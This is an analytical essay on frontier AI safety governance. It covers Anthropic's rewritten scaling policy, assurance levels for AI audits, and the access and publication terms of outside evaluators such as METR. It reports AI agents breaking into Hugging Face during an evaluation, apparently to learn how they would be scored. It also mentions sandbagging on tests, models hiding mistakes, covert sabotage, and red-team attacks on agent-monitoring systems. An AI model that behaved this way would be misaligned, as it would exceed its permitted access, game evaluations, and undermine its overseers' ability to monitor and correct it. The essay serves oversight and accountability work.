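Yet Anthropic commits to very little of this. It must obtain a full outside review only if a risk report covers a *highly capable* model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this description, and its officers and governing bodies decide whether the omissions are serious enough. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company, sees a nearly complete report and publishes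 an opinion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still decide whether to release the model. A separate yearly review by a third party checks only whether Anthropic has followed its procedures.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky said he was excited about the rewrite, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of the main goals of RSPs. He had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. A promise could do all this without being ironclad, as long as the company would be embarrassed to fall short.

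He thought the old promise failed because it set impossible goals. He wrote that a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The ASL-3 goal of stopping misuse was hard but achievable, so people worked on it. The goals for the next level were so remote that the company could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or keep making small improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

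He also described what he called a grey zone, in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it could not show that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company might be in this position for years. Karnofsky expected that if it paused on such evidence, outsiders would think it deluded and its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not believe anyone could specify them in advance.

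Karnofsky argued that Anthropic's policy discouraged candid risk assessment. Staff knew that if they declared a model to be over the next threshold, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected people to write more candid risk reports if a bad finding had less drastic consequences.

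This is a good reason not to let a company decide whether its own model has crossed a line, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing it, because an outside judge would relieve much of the same pressure. Karnofsky responds that suitable judges were hard to find. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could damage the company with an unfair opinion that it could not easily rebut in public. Many candidates also had social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. Even an independent judge could not have stopped competitors from overtaking a company that paused.

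### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people who had followed the policy closely thought so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had admitted in advance that it would not keep the commitment. But he argued that people had relied on it, and that breaking it made later agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He thought Anthropic now offered only statements of intent. This slightly overstates the change, because the company still promises to publish risk reports and keep its existing protections, but people who saw it drop one commitment have reason to trust the next one less.

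Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its word and pause. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold it accountable for having made the promise. A company may be right to admit early that it can't keep a promise, but people will still have reason to trust its next one less.

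The documents support the critics on what Anthropic first promised. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, the company wrote that it was adopting its rules unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect. Supporters also saw the policy as a commitment to pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, from October 2023, recommended RSPs as a concrete alternative to a vaguer campaign for a pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another, aysja, said that people had made career decisions based on it.

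Karnofsky replied that the RSP had always been a first version, and that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is true of version 2, from October 2024, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. But version 1 made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Mowshowitz also points out that under version 3 Anthropic may reach a dangerous threshold first, before any competitor has met version 2's condition.

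Karnofsky has a better defence than his employer. ARC Evals' 2023 outline allowed a developer to continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, but it had to say openly that its work was no longer safe. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant quoted a similar clause from Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie paper, which would release a company from its commitments once a non-signatory was "close to building more capable models". This is the looser of the two exceptions he had left open in 2023. Karnofsky also acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He said there was probably some truth in the claims that people had relied on that impression, though he had seen few specific examples.

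Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. If Anthropic was not going to pause, they preferred that it say so, and they valued the new information about internal models. They worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without publishing anything comparable. Karnofsky thought this would do little harm, because he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own under such a policy. If he is right, the old promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic protected the public less than they appeared to.

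### A rule in the hands of its author

Anthropic had adjusted the policy in smaller ways long before version 3. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The new version allowed six months between tests instead of three. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

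Each of these changes may have been sensible, and the public knows about the late tests only because Anthropic disclosed them. But the same company missed the requirement, decided how much that mattered and rewrote the rule. A manufacturer may vote on the committee for UL's toaster oven standard, but it cannot amend the standard alone after an inspector finds a fault.

The policy did restrain Anthropic to some extent: it got the whole company to work on classifiers, and Karnofsky needed about a year to get it changed. It restrained Anthropic most when compliance was burdensome but possible, and stopped restraining it when compliance might have meant losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic's history doesn't prove that other companies would behave the same way, but Anthropic was the first to make such a promise and talked about it the most, so there is little reason to expect a less committed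 company to do better.

Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic would still be assessing its own work, and suggested that it could help create outside reviewers by committing to work with them. In version 3.2, two months after the rewrite, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewer. This takes part of the decision away from the managers who want to release the model, although the reviewer's opinion is still only advisory.

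## What would an audit of an AI company examine, and how much assurance can it give?

In an audit, an outsider with access to confidential information would judge a company's safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest design so far, proposes that auditors verify a company's claims, such as how much computation it used to train a model, and check its systems and practices against standards. Testing only a public chatbot, however well, would not count as an audit in this sense because the tester sees no confidential information.

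The paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1 the auditor accepts much of what the company says, while at AAL-4 the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is trying to cheat. It estimates that the best assessments of frontier AI had reached only AAL-1 by the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. They tested a model at one moment, and companies often updated it afterwards without giving them access to reassess it. Few evaluators looked at safeguards or at how a company made decisions. Contracts were usually confidential, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they used, which made it hard for anyone to follow up.

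### Why the auditor would look at the whole company

An audit finding can be correct about one model but misleading about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an *abstraction error* and describes several ways it can happen. A company has many models, including research models that only its staff use and versions for particular customers, and the auditor may see only the safest ones. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside a program that strings together many actions. Filters on the public product don't help if a thief copies the model's weights and runs it without the filters. The paper reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

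Changes to the systems around a model can also make an audit misleading. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading, on ai.rud.is, of the company's report. The classifiers are separate programs from the model, so an auditor could have tested the model thoroughly and still missed the gap.

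Models can also do harm before a company releases them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. An audit of released products would have had no reason to cover that evaluation. METR has begun to examine this kind of risk. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor each company's own agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

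*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine a company's models and safeguards, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters partly because large training runs use a lot of computing power, so usage records may reveal a model that nobody mentioned. Governance includes who writes the safety documents and what pressures they are under, which helps the auditor decide how far to trust those documents. For instance, an auditor who interviewed Anthropic's staff might learn that Karnofsky felt pressure to reach reassuring conclusions, which reading the conclusions alone would not reveal.

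The paper's list of risks is also broad. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and sabotage, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out wider effects on society, such as economic upheaval. Even so, few people could competently judge both a bioweapons test and a chatbot's effect on lonely users. The paper proposes a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. An audit may still cover only one area if the auditor says so.

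### One claim at four levels of assurance

These are the paper's estimates for each level. It describes the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Usual length | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
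| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company claims that its new model does not cross its biology threshold. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold if novices using it can answer half of a set of laboratory questions. The company reports that in its own trial they answered 41 per cent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

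An AAL-1 auditor can send questions to several versions of the model and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also sees the model's written reasoning, an overview of the safeguards and a few internal documents, and it interviews key staff. To check the biology claim, it would ask the model its own secret questions and spend some time trying to get better answers. The auditor would probably notice if the model were far more capable than the company's trial suggested.

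If the auditor noticed nothing, it could report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that the model crosses the threshold. But it would be taking the company's word that the trial took place as described, that customers will get the model it tested, and that the company has no more capable version elsewhere. It could also miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call work at this level an audit.

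At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It sees the company's full safety argument, samples of its logs and training data, and records of its decisions and its use of computing power. It also interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, and repeats some of the company's tests. AAL-2 is meant to catch selective reporting. In the biology case, the auditor might discover from the logs that the company ran the trial three times, with scores of 41, 49 and 54 per cent, and reported only the lowest.

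The auditor would also look for signs that the model was *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests, and would compare statistical patterns to check that the public is using the model it examined. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. For example, if another team has quietly trained a biology version of the model for a drug company, the auditor may never find out.

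An AAL-3 auditor probably would, because it has access to every model, including the weights, and may examine any system, process or decision. It stays for years, brings in specialists as needed, and is paid by someone other than the company. It also compares the company's computing power with the training runs it has disclosed, since a large unexplained remainder could mean a hidden model. If the drug company's version scored 58 per cent, the auditor would know that the original claim was true of one model and false of another. Its conclusion would also be suspended automatically if the company retrained the model or made another important change, until someone reviewed it again. The auditor still has to assume that its monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

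AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases where a company or country has strong reasons to cheat. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several independent teams would inspect sites without notice, use logs that reveal tampering, take apart samples of the hardware, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could discover, for example, that the company had given earlier auditors a weakened copy of the model, or had trained the real one on pathogen data in a small hidden run. They still could not rule out a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Several million dollars a year looks like a low estimate for this work.

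Even an AAL-4 audit may establish something of little value. If the laboratory questions are a poor measure of whether a novice could make a weapon, the auditor can be almost certain that the model scores below the threshold without knowing whether it is dangerous. The paper recommends that auditors choose their own measures and judge companies against regulations and best practice as well as the companies' own policies. But it acknowledges that there are no agreed detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI yet. Until there are, an auditor can more easily determine whether a company followed its own rule than whether the rule was good enough.

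A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that the company's safeguards are terrible. The public has long misunderstood financial audits in a similar way, tending to believe that they guarantee there is no fraud, which is more than auditors undertake to establish.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 may matter most in practice. A company under commercial pressure can mislead people without running a secret laboratory, by choosing the most flattering of several results or by no longer looking once it has a reassuring one. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor has a good chance of noticing this.

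### What the industry's version leaves to the developer

Developers had described a more modest role for outsiders five months earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, reported on its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report lists three possible functions for outside assessors, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. It may repeat a test, review the test's design, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision. For the biology claim, it could put the same questions to the model again and check whether rewording them slightly changes the score. It could also ask whether the questions cover the steps where people trying to make biological weapons actually get stuck. The forum acknowledges that these methods have weaknesses. For example,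 someone who reviews only the design of a test won't find mistakes made while running it.

For robustness, the assessor uses its own methods to test the model, including attempts to get past the safeguards. This is close to part of what an AAL-1 auditor does. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, perhaps for a test that involves classified information. This is useful, but an outsider who does it under the developer's control is part of the first party in ISO/IEC's terms.

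The forum's scheme is less demanding than an audit. It focuses on dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and explicitly excludes broader auditing and checks on legal compliance. It describes practices that member companies use or are considering, but does not require them. Developers decide whether, when and how deeply to involve assessors.

The forum suggests that a model far from a dangerous threshold may need only a limited check of the developer's work, while one near the threshold might also benefit from independent tests. This saves effort, but the developer's tests come first and largely determine how far from the threshold the model appears to be. A company whose tests understate the danger could therefore get the lightest outside check.

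The forum has practical reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, repeating tests takes time and computing power, and some methods involve trade secrets. Companies already do some of what the forum's scheme describes, which in Karnofsky's experience makes a requirement easier to write into law.

### AVERI

Neither scheme is detailed enough for an auditor to follow as written. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, is trying to fill in the details. One of its founders, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the institute a think tank and writes that it isn't trying to be "the auditors exactly", though it plans some pilot audits with companies.

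AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped found. Brundage regards AEF-1 as an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" that answers practical questions, such as when auditors should see how a company trains its models and whether they should work on company laptops. AVERI also builds tools such as BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's internal tests without publishing them.

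AVERI's donors are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides a majority of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. At least one donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in audits. It has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that insurers will offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

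### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented attempts at something like an audit are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and other material. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that the models, whether used inside or outside the company, would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so the grade isn't wholly independent, but AAL-1 is the lowest level on the scale and so hardly flatters METR. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, but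 identified places where further analysis would improve the report.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's case on the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model doing this was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This was an objection to the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, which anticipated revisions to Anthropic's public report.

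In its next risk report, a 186-page document from August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to ai.rud.is, the company was noticeably less confident in this than before, because its best tests of whether models could do research tasks had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

METR published its second review of the subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 5 November 2026, after receiving a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold should come well before the danger. A company that decides too late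 that it has crossed one loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

The review was part of an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. That rate is close to the threshold for a highly capable model in version 3 of the RSP, which was two years of progress in one, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an updated threshold for automated research.

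This evidence varies in quality. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure came partly from informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of how long their work would otherwise have taken. The scores come from an index that Anthropic maintains itself. An AAL-2 auditor would have to repeat a sample of the underlying tests.

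By the paper's criteria, the November review probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. This is an inference, not an official grade. The length of the investigation, the staff interviews and the amount of internal data are closer to AAL-2. But the review covered a single risk and relied on some of the company's own measurements, and METR did not have the access to the whole company that AAL-3 requires.

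Readers get less assurance than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main report on the investigation, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. He may well be right, but readers then have to trust METR for much of the case, just as METR would have to trust Anthropic at AAL-1.

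The review also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. It appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more, known to METR as Model 3 and Model 4.

In October, METR had reviewed another part of the August report with much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. That section contains a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably stop some kinds of harmful behaviour before they caused a catastrophe. A reviewer with only the report can find a weak link in the argument but cannot test a model to check a claim. By the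 AAL criteria, this review probably falls below AAL-1, which includes testing. Because both reviews came from METR, sixteen days apart, and concerned the same report, someone who heard only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report would not know which kind of review it was unless the assurance level was stated.

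## On what terms do outside evaluators work with AI companies?

AI companies still set most of the terms. They choose their evaluators, decide what to show them and usually keep some control over what the evaluators publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much wider access than before and gave up any right to veto its findings. OpenAI promised similar terms in September but agreed to less in November.

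At first, outside evaluators could expect little more than a short time with a model before its release. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 on these terms in the first half of 2023. The group, by then called METR, later said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its results to influence the releases, and it had not had enough access for a proper evaluation. Even this limited access seemed to lapse for a while. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since those two tests.

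Testing before release later became more common. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". But in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often had limited access, information and time.

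METR worked on more generous terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR could also tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or the main evidence.

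### Why put an evaluator inside the company?

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer for an extended period, with nearly the same access as an employee. Visiting evaluators have to ask for evidence, so they need to know that it exists. An embedded evaluator can search old discussions, find a test that nobody mentioned, and ask the person who ran it why it stopped.

In an essay in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators such as METR at the company. He said they would be able to verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and assess how well its models were aligned, and that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators. Days later OpenAI said the evaluators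 should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work but not the authority behind it, because Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, while a bank cannot switch regulators if it dislikes the inspectors.

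### The dispute over publication

If Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* is right, the companies' first offers were less generous than their public promises. Two people familiar with the talks told the agency that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that bar applied to whole organisations, METR would find it hard to study several companies at once, as it had done that spring.

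Both companies disputed the report, though their replies confirmed part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But if a company decides for itself what is confidential, redaction may give it similar control to approval. Under one contract that Reuters saw, an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

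The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the people working on an evaluation can open its private copy of the code.

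Better security would settle only part of the dispute, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company finds a cheaper way to train its agents, and the method also makes them better at hiding mistakes. An evaluator who leaves out the method can still report that the agents hide their mistakes, but other researchers cannot check whether the training method is the cause or look for the same problem elsewhere.

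Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed more specific terms. It said developers should let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and should be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may not speak freely with a manager listening, and prompt publication matters because a finding about a model can be out of date within months. Under the last term, companies could still withhold some things but would have to tell readers they had done so.

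### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

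METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking for approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe what kind of information is missing, but it cannot reveal the information.

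METR had already done something like this in March, when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In its published review, METR assessed the scope of the redactions and said whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. Such a review puts some pressure on a company, since an unconvincing redaction may embarrass it. But if METR disagrees with a redaction, readers still have no way to judge who is right.

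An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions and still be unable to show readers the evidence for them, as happened with METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic. But METR must have begun that review before the October announcement, so it may not have worked entirely under the new terms.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the first level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. At the third, they also get access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those at the second level.

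SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic must approve the new review, so silence from SecureBio would not show that it had found nothing serious, because Anthropic might have refused to let it publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

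Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was supposed to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic announced the partnership in September, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. The work is to cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. In October Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also talking to other evaluators, including Hugging Face.

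These terms meet much of what METR had asked for the day before, at least for METR itself. The ban on seeing the architecture may matter more than it appears to, because evaluators get much of their evidence by reading a model's written reasoning. A design that moved more of that reasoning out of readable text would make the model harder to monitor, and METR might notice this without being allowed to examine the design responsible.

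### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had let outsiders into its offices before making its pledge. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR had just published an outline of the questions that investigators of such an incident should answer and the access they might need.

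The investigators were scheduled to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had written and done, and received a more complete set only on the last visit. On the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete transcripts.

METR published the results on 26 August. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident.

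The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. People who check the passages an agent selects may never find out about an important one it overlooked.

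OpenAI also influenced the report. It redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Depending on invitations can therefore influence what evaluators publish even if the company makes no threat.

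OpenAI's terms were tighter in a separate exercise that summer, the three-week test of its agent-monitoring systems. One researcher each from METR and Redwood had what they called deep access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and their company-issued devices never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. They expected more transparency in future.

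### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

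OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their letter, but OpenAI did not explain what the breach was. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not report a connection with the Hugging Face inquiry, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

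The public evidence does not show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to help investigators may share more than the company's rules allow while believing that the job requires it. The uncertainty is a problem for evaluators because, if OpenAI's remaining staff don't know what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to tell outsiders as little as possible, whatever access the contract provides. The signatories of the September letter had asked for protection from retaliation, but a rule that protects only evaluators would not protect the employees who answer their questions.

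Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. But in November, METR was one of the four organisations that OpenAI signed agreements with.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. The table gives their main terms, as quoted or described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's first assessment is about *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

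| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
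| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will share source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model saved during training, according to the company announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than ARC Evals had in 2023. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

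This access is still hard to call employee-like. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that she values such conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

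Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and that it limits the conclusions, but it can't report that the system was off. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer can be mistaken. But it also lets OpenAI withhold damaging information that Apollo can't verify independently.

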